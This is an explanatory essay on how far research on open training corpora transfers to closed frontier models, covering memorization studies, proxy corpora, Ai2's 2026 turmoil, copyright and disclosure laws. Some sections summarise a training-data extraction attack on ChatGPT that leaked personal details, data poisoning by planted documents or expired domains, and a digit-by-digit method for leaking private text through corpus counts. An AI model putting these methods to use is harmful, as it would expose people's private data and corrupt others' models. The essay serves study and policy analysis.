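Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work into an Intelligence Index. The table gives November 2026 scores from the firm's comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Intelligence Index 5.0.1 |
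|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 104B | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774B | 50B | 35 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | 27B | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | 375B | 23B | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120B | 12B | 14 |

K2 Horizon is the best candidate for a fully open model in this group, but it is unclear whether its training data and code are public yet. It comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. In September, MBZUAI (2026) announced that all six models in the family came with their training data. According to the flagship's model card (IFM, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*), the data and training code "will be released". The card for a smaller model, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, lists both as public.

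Artificial Analysis also rates openness. Olmo 3.1 32B, Apertus 70B and K2-V2, an earlier IFM model, share the top score of 89 out of 100, with full marks for access to their data. None of them has a score on the current Intelligence Index. *K2-V2* (2025) describes its model as the strongest fully open model at the time of release, with performance approaching that of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters as Apertus 70B and 350 times as many as the largest Hubble model.

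The best closed models are further ahead, and their developers don't disclose their sizes. In September, on an older version of the index, Artificial Analysis gave 53 points to both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and 42 to GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-best open-weight model. These scores can't be compared with K2 Horizon's 18, which comes from the newer version.

The gap also varies with the task. IFM reports that K2 Horizon scores 87.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scores 91.1%. On CritPt, which tests research-level physics, K2 Horizon scores 8.6% and Sonnet 5 scores 16.9%. An experiment that uses exam questions to measure hazardous knowledge may therefore make open and closed models look more alike than they are.

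### What differs besides size

Qwen3.8 27B scores slightly higher than K2 Horizon with less than a tenth of the total parameters, though both use a similar number for each token. Data and training methods evidently matter a lot too.

Secret corpora probably contain text that no public corpus has. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, presume that developers keep their data secret partly to hide private, user-specific or licensed material. Developers also generate training text with other models, and unpublished synthetic datasets appear nowhere on the web.

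Open developers leave out text that they can't safely redistribute. Common Pile has only openly licensed and public-domain text, and Apertus respects website owners' requests not to be crawled. A developer who doesn't publish its corpus has less reason to be so selective. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*. Researchers studying Common Pile would learn little about how much a model like that memorizes from recent novels.

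Commercial developers may also repeat text more often. A small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one of similar ability, but good text is limited, so long training tends to involve several passes over the same data. Nasr and colleagues suspect this is one reason ChatGPT memorized so much. Finally, chat models go through extensive post-training, which can change what a model reveals without removing what it learned.

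### The case against transfer

The abilities that most worry safety researchers may exist only in the largest models. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering pretraining data can keep a 6.9-billion-parameter model from answering questions about hazardous biology. A would-be attacker would want more, such as help planning an experiment and working out why it failed. If a small model can't give such help even when trained on the full corpus, removing documents can't show which ones the ability depends on.

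Training models to reason at length may also weaken the link between what a model can do and how often its corpus states the relevant facts. IFM's comparison table has a suggestive example. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, GLM 5.2 scores 41.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 41.3%. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall, GLM 5.2 answers 24% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 5 answers 40%. Part of the gap arises because GLM 5.2 declines to answer more often, but the two models seem to reach nearly the same exam score with different amounts of stored knowledge. A developer who predicted the exam score by counting the documents that state relevant facts could be badly wrong.

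### The case for transfer

Open and closed models both learn by predicting the next token, and much of their training text comes from the same public web. Where researchers have trained models of several sizes, many effects change steadily with size rather than appearing suddenly. Some findings have also held for models with secret training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that test scores rose in two Qwen models, as in Olmo 3, after training on reworded benchmark questions, and Anthropic lowered hazardous-knowledge scores by filtering its own corpus.

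These arguments work best for basic processes such as memorization and forgetting. They are weaker for abilities that no open model has yet shown, because a steady trend among models that all fail a task doesn't predict when a larger one will succeed.

### The same phases in different models

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested how similarly different models learn. The researchers examined 1,418 saved models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some were trained on The Pile and others on OpenWebText, a smaller web corpus. Most were transformers, the standard design for language models, but the researchers also trained models with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

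They took words in ordinary sentences and used infini-gram to check that none of the sentences occurred in the training data. For each checkpoint, they fitted the probability that the model gave to a word w with a simple formula:

log p(w) ≈ a + b₁ log p₁(w) + b₅ log p₅(w) + c · sim(w).

Here p₁ is the word's overall frequency in a corpus, p₅ is its frequency after the preceding four words, and sim measures how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

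Every model went through the same three phases. At first, its predictions followed word frequency more and more closely. Then the weight on single words (b₁) fell while the weight on five-word sequences (b₅) rose. In the last phase, both changed slowly. At its best, early in training, the formula explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. After the first few steps, it always explained at least half.

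Michaelov and colleagues' results hardly changed when they took the word counts from the corpus that a model had not trained on. For common words and phrases, then, researchers studying a model with a secret corpus can use another large English corpus in its place. We can't infer the same for rare passages, which may be in one corpus and missing from the other.

The results also give reason for caution about extending them to frontier models. In the last phase, the formula fitted the largest Pythia models worst, which suggests that larger models rely more on patterns that simple counts don't capture. Larger Pythia models reached the phases earlier, but among the GPT-2-style models, the larger size reached them later. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters, and none of the models had been through post-training.

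### Matching ChatGPT's output with public text

Nasr and colleagues tested memorization directly in a closed model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. They couldn't search its training data, so they built a proxy corpus from public data, merging The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma into nine terabytes of text. They indexed it with suffix arrays, which took up 45 terabytes.

They counted an output as memorized if it contained at least 50 tokens in a row from the proxy. To choose that length, they looked for chance overlaps between the corpora and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length to be safe. They also excluded repetitive strings, such as lists of numbers.

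An attack that made a widely used closed model abandon its chat style extracted more than 10,000 different memorized passages with $200 worth of queries. Of the outputs checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized personal details. The memorization found in Pythia and similar models therefore also occurs in at least one closed model.

Ordinary tests would have missed most of this memorization. The researchers gave the chat model the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases. A related OpenAI model with less chat training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did so in 75% of cases. Both models had evidently memorized the passages, but chat training had made the first much less likely to continue a text. The prefix test that works for Pythia can therefore make a chat model look far safer than it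 is.

The study also compared models of different sizes within six families. In all six, the larger models produced more distinct memorized sequences than the smaller ones in the same number of generated tokens. Three of these families (Pythia, GPT-Neo and RedPajama-INCITE) have public training data, and three (LLaMA, Falcon and OPT) do not. The largest of these models had 65 billion parameters.

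Comparing model families is harder because a proxy may resemble one model's training data more than another's. Mistral 7B produced 13 times as many distinct memorized sequences as Falcon 7B, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the proxy alone could cause such a large difference. The difference is more convincing because the proxy includes RefinedWeb, which is part of Falcon's training data and should have made Falcon's memorized sequences easier to find.

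### Copying in ordinary conversations

Few users attack a chat model to extract its training data, so *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama on ordinary writing tasks. The 3,696 prompts asked for texts such as travel posts, tutorials, film reviews and short stories. For each answer, the researchers measured the share of characters that were part of a string of at least 50 characters also found in a ten-terabyte web collection.

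The average ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in more than 70,000 real conversations with older models. These figures are lower bounds on overlap with the training data, because the web collection ended in March 2022 and excluded the developers' private sources. But they overstate memorization in the usual sense, because fifty characters is only about a dozen tokens and many of the matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

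For comparison, Aerni and colleagues measured how much human writing overlapped with the web collection, using texts people posted online after the models' training data ended. The median overlap was zero for stories, explanations and film reviews. The average for film reviews was over 7%, largely because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped almost entirely with the collection, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

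A second comparison used news articles that the models wrote about real events. Overlap with the proxy was almost twice as high for events before the end of a model's training data as for later ones. Aerni and colleagues attribute the difference to memorization. The proxy may also have contributed, because it could contain reports on the earlier events but not the later ones, and articles about the same event tend to share names and phrases.

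Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Barmina and colleagues found similar rates in fully open models, where 0.4% to 2.8% of outputs prompted by ordinary sentences contained a 50-token match, or roughly 150 to 200 characters. Code was common among the longest copies in both studies, though neither set out to prompt for it. The two studies used different prompts and output lengths, so the rates may be close partly by chance, but the general pattern seems to carry over to closed chat models.

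A system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that discouraged copying reduced the average overlap, from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models. Even then, the models sometimes reproduced 600 to 700 characters in a row, so an operator can't rely on such a prompt to prevent the worst cases.

### Frequency and recall in closed models

Smith and colleagues most directly tested whether closed models also recall common subjects better. They asked 38 models, some of them closed, for scholarly references. In 37 of the models, references tended to be better on topics with more published papers. The median rank correlation was 0.55.

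The link was almost absent in two large models, Grok 3 (−0.04) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.02). Smith and colleagues explain the DeepSeek result by the model's high scores on nearly every topic, which leave little room for a correlation. If so, its poor result on the rarest topic looks more like an exception than the end of a steady decline. They offer no such explanation for Grok 3. With only 24 topics per model, a single correlation is imprecise, so neither result shows that the link disappears in frontier models. The main formula leaves out models that reason before answering, so it can't show whether reasoning weakens the link.

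### What a proxy corpus can miss

A match in a proxy corpus is good evidence that a model memorized a passage, if the passage is long and the model produced it. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the passage was absent from the training data. Suppose the proxy contains a share c of the documents in the real corpus, chosen at random, and a passage occurs in k of those documents. The chance that the proxy contains none of them is

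P(no copy) = (1 − c)ᵏ.

If the proxy holds 40% of the real corpus and the passage occurs five times in that corpus, the chance that a search of the proxy misses every copy is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the passage occurs once, the chance is 60%. Someone who initially thought the passage was equally likely to occur once or not at all should still give a 38% chance that it occurs after an unsuccessful search (0.6 / 1.6).

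The proxy's coverage also differs between sources. The table gives the chance of finding no copy for three kinds of text. The 5% figure is for a source that public corpora mostly lack, such as a small forum or a foreign-language archive.

| Copies in the real corpus | Ordinary web text (40% covered) | Poorly covered source (5%) | Licensed text absent from the proxy (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 100% |
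| 5 | 8% | 77% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 36% | 100% |

For licensed text, more copies don't help, because the proxy has none of them. The formula also holds only if the proxy includes or misses each copy independently. If all five copies are on one website, and the proxy includes either the whole site or none of it, the chance of missing all five goes back up to 60%. Rare technical text is especially likely to be concentrated on a few sites.

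Nasr and colleagues measured how much their own proxy missed. They searched Google by hand for text from 494 ChatGPT outputs and found 150 of them on the web, while the proxy contained only 70. Part of the difference arises because the manual search also accepted nearly exact matches. Taken at face value, these counts mean the proxy contained 47% of the outputs that the web search found. If each of those passages had five independent copies in ChatGPT's training data, a proxy holding only about 12% of the data would produce that result, so coverage of 40% may be optimistic.

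A larger proxy of the same kind would help only a little. Nasr and colleagues estimated that doubling the size of theirs would reveal about 20% more memorized text, which would raise the 70 matches to 84, still far below 150. The mix of sources also matters. RefinedWeb contained the fewest matches of the four corpora, and almost all the matches in RedPajama also appeared in the other three.

Counting hazardous pages in a public proxy corpus such as Dolma can also overestimate how much a developer's model could have learned from them, because the developer may have filtered those pages out of its own data.

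Open weights partly make up for secret training data. Merullo and colleagues used a model's internal workings to roughly estimate how common a term was in its training data. Their method doesn't work through an ordinary chat interface.

### Which conclusions need the developer's own data

One clear failure can show that a safeguard is unreliable. String matching missed most of the reworded test questions in Olmo 3's data, and it would have the same weakness with paraphrases in any other corpus. A model trained without exact copies of a passage can still complete it if near-copies remain. A closed developer that relies on either safeguard should explain why its case differs. ChatGPT, a closed model, shows that a chat model can pass a standard memorization test and still reveal its training data.

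Quantitative predictions require a trend across model sizes. Researchers can extend the trend for memorization by testing large open-weight models, but for poisoning and filtering they would have to pretrain the large models themselves. The finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough to poison a model comes from models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 200 times larger. The best evidence that filtering becomes more effective with size covers models only up to 1.8 billion parameters. Both trends may continue, but neither is a sound basis for a precise claim about a frontier model.

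Without the developer's data, researchers can't determine whether a particular test question leaked, how many documents state a hazardous fact or what a filter left in. Results from Dolma can help a developer decide what to look for in its own data, but they can't replace searching it. For studying memorization, access to the model before chat training would be a useful substitute for the data. Nasr and colleagues argue that auditing ChatGPT is difficult without such access, and their 75% completion rate on the less heavily chat-trained model suggests how much it could reveal.

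## Who can publish a training corpus, and what publication risks

Much of the recent research on open corpora depends on one supplier, Ai2. Spiesberger and colleagues' search for reworded test questions, Matlin and colleagues' map of social reasoning and Goodfire's work on preference data all used text that Ai2 published. In 2026 Ai2 lost many of the people who produced that text, and its main funder began to change how it awards money.

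### Ai2 in 2026

On 12 March, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Later that month GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Microsoft was hiring him and Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the OLMo project. GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. One of them is Luca Soldaini, the first author of the paper on the original Dolma corpus.

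Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. The fund is replacing Ai2's annual budget with grants for individual proposals, and GeekWire's unnamed sources expect it to prefer practical applications to open foundation models. The fund said only that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that it was still developing its own strategy, so the move towards applied work is a prediction, though a well-informed one. Google also funded an applied project in November, giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026).

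Ai2 still has substantial funding for open models. GeekWire reported that the departures did not affect a five-year, $152 million project, backed by the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA, to build open models for science. That is about $30 million a year, or eleven times the rental cost of the processors that trained Olmo 3's largest reasoning model. But processors are only part of the expense. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which rates how much AI companies disclose, cites IBM's estimate that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. The project could probably pay for more models of Olmo 3's size, but not for competing with the largest companies.

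Ai2 has also continued to publish. It presented two more language models, Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, at a conference in October. On 30 November it released the Olmicro suite, and the next day it released DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter research agent, with its code and data. But its main pretraining corpus is still Dolma 3, from 2025. As that corpus ages, it becomes less useful for questions about newer text, such as whether a test published in 2026 has leaked onto the web.

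Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, also left in 2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he asks why the models were influential despite being far from the frontier, and describes Ai2's best work as "research infrastructure". Public training recipes let outsiders investigate more specific questions about training than Ai2 could ever have answered itself. Lambert is judging his own team's work, but outside studies support him. Besides the work on social reasoning and preference data, Ai2 lists outside findings on gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. Lambert also thinks fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and falling further back. If so, researchers can still study how models learn facts from web text, but will find it harder to study how the latest training methods change what a model does with those facts.

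### The other publishers

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

Apertus depends least on technology companies, since a Swiss public consortium trained it on public supercomputers, but its future relies on public budgets. Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model on Google's processors, through a Google programme for researchers. NVIDIA sells the processors that other developers train on, so it has a commercial reason to keep adding to its partly public Nemotron data. NVIDIA declined to take part in the Transparency Index. It also helps fund Ai2, so a change in its strategy could affect two of the main suppliers.

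### Copyright and closed websites

The Pile originally included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site, which made up about an eighth of its text. EleutherAI described the collection openly, and Meta named it as a source in its report on the first LLaMA models. Authors who sued Meta in 2023 cited that report. That year, Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, had Books3 removed from the site that hosted it. Meta's report on Llama 2 no longer listed the sources of its training data. Documenting training data makes a developer easier to sue, and Wan and colleagues name copyright suits as one reason developers keep their data secret. They also note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case.

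The judge in the Anthropic case ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Publishing a corpus raises a further legal question, because the publisher distributes copies to other people. Even if every court allowed developers to train on copyrighted books, Ai2 or EleutherAI might still have no right to publish a corpus containing them.

Website owners are also restricting what AI crawlers can collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, these restrictions had come to cover about 5% of the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most important and regularly updated sources. Many open corpora depend on Common Crawl, which respects such restrictions. A company with a secret corpus can buy a licence from a publisher instead, but that doesn't help a fully open developer much, since a licence to train on a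 newspaper's archive does not normally include the right to republish it.

Common Pile's strict licence rules avoid most of these disputes, but they leave it with less than a tenth as many tokens as Dolma 3's training mix and little recent fiction or journalism. The loss may matter less for research on hazardous knowledge, because Common Pile includes many scientific papers and patents. An open licence doesn't make a corpus safe, since an openly licensed paper can still describe a dangerous technique or contain someone's email address.

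Some developers publish web addresses instead of the content, as Apertus does for some of its images. This avoids distributing copies, but pages disappear, so later researchers can't rebuild the same dataset. Someone could also buy an expired domain and put new material at a listed address to poison the training data of anyone who downloads it later.

### What a searchable corpus exposes

Nearly everything in these corpora was on the public web, so publishing them reveals few secrets. But if someone takes down a page with their home address on it, a published corpus keeps the old copy even after the page drops out of ordinary search engines. Anyone who downloads the corpus can also search it for patterns such as phone numbers. Subramani and colleagues used rules to count the phone numbers in The Pile, and someone else could use the same rules to list them just as easily.

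The worst known case is LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took it offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Outsiders could discover the problem only because the list was public, and a secret dataset with the same contents might never have been corrected. But during the almost two years the list was online, people looking for such images could also have used it to find them.

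For hazardous science, a phrase index probably adds only modest risk. Someone who knows the relevant technical term can type it into a search engine, and someone who doesn't would get more help from a chatbot than from a list of matching documents. Labels that rank documents by how useful they are to an attacker are more dangerous than the text, so a research group could reasonably publish a corpus without them.

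### Open, filtered or supervised

The best argument for full release is that outsiders find mistakes the developer has missed, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with the leaked ZebraLogic puzzles. Anyone can search a released corpus, including people the developer would never have invited. The main objection is that release is irreversible. Rights Alliance got Books3 removed from one website but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

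A developer could instead remove dangerous subjects before release, which makes the corpus less useful to attackers but also prevents outsiders from studying the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues needed both the filtered and unfiltered text to show that filtering works, because they compared models trained on each. With only the filtered version, an outsider can look for hazardous pages that the filter missed, but can't see which harmless pages it deleted or test whether it made any difference.

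Filtering also can't keep harmful documents from attackers once the full corpus is public. Anyone can compare the filtered version with the full one and list the documents that were removed. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter would give an attacker a poor list because it also removed so much harmless text. A more accurate filter would remove less harmless text, but the resulting list would be much more useful to an attacker.

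Under supervised access, the corpus stays secret and approved researchers query it on the developer's machines. This could let researchers search the training data of the most capable models, which no open corpus can do. At least one company, IBM, seems to allow something similar already. Wan and colleagues gave it full marks on their questions about training data, one of which was whether a third party has direct access to the data.

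One objection to private access is that the developer controls the conditions. In its copyright suit, the New York Times had experts search OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the experts' search results on one of the machines, apparently by accident. A safety researcher usually would not have a court to enforce their access, as those experts did. Other scientists also can't check a result without the same access.

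Supervised access can leak text too, even if researchers see only counts. Suppose the words "Jane Doe's phone number is" occur once in the corpus. A researcher can add each of the ten possible next digits, and only the right one will return a count of one. Repeating this for each digit reveals a ten-digit number in at most 100 queries, while guessing the whole number at once could take up to ten billion. The developer could hide all counts below ten, but then nobody could study rare facts or private details. A better safeguard is to approve and record each researcher's queries, which is slow but leaves rare text open to study.

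A developer could also combine the three arrangements by publishing most of a new corpus and reserving the hazardous part for approved researchers, who could then run the comparisons that need both parts. This works only if the developer separates the two parts before the first release.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers use the template to name large public datasets and, for text they crawled themselves, the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. They report the amount of text much less precisely, by choosing one of three bands. One band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would cover both the corpus of the smallest Olmicro model and all of Dolma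 3's mix.

OpenAI's summaries of training content are dated 29 July 2026 for GPT-5.5 and 30 July for GPT-5.2. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. The Astra summary's statements about the types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so readers may not learn what data OpenAI added for a later version.

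California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists twelve required topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. The law does not require a searchable list of works, and it has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

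The first filings were general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size as "trillions of tokens". The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's filing as more structured and expects other developers to follow these two examples. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller company, describes the company's data as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which would fit almost any commercial model.

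xAI, the developer of Grok, has sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard the company's appeal on 18 November, and Popular AI found no ruling by 28 November. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that if California accepts filings as general as OpenAI's, xAI will find it hard to argue that complying would reveal its secrets. But filings that vague would also be of little use to researchers. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief in July arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems.

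The latest Transparency Index, from December 2025, shows how little companies disclosed before these laws took effect. Training data was among the areas where the thirteen companies it covers scored lowest.

| Company | How it acquired its data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
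| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all thirteen | 31% | 15% |

The second column covers size, languages, subject areas, outside access, and whether someone could rebuild the dataset. Without IBM, its average would be about 8%. The average overall score fell from 58 to 41 out of 100 in a year, but more than half of the questions were new and some of the others had become stricter, so companies didn't necessarily become more secretive. A clearer sign of declining cooperation is that 30% of the companies the project contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to its website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

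None of the tests that researchers run on open corpora can be run on a legal summary.

| Test | What it requires | What a summary can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of harmful or private text | The text, or a large random sample | Broad categories of data |
| Correlating fact frequency with recall | A count for each fact | Nothing |
| Matching outputs to the corpus | Searchable text | Names of public datasets for a proxy corpus |
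| Searching for test questions | Searchable text from every training stage | Dates that may rule out a leak |
| Removing or planting text | The full corpus and the means to retrain | Nothing |
| Estimating influence | The text and the model's weights | Nothing |

The data collection dates are the most useful item, since a model can't have trained on a test written after its developer stopped collecting data. But they help only if the developer gives a final date for all stages of training, and many developers keep collecting data.

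Developers could disclose much more without publishing any of the text. For example, they could search their corpora for the questions in each public benchmark and report how many they found. Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on whether they measure and disclose this overlap, and none received the point.
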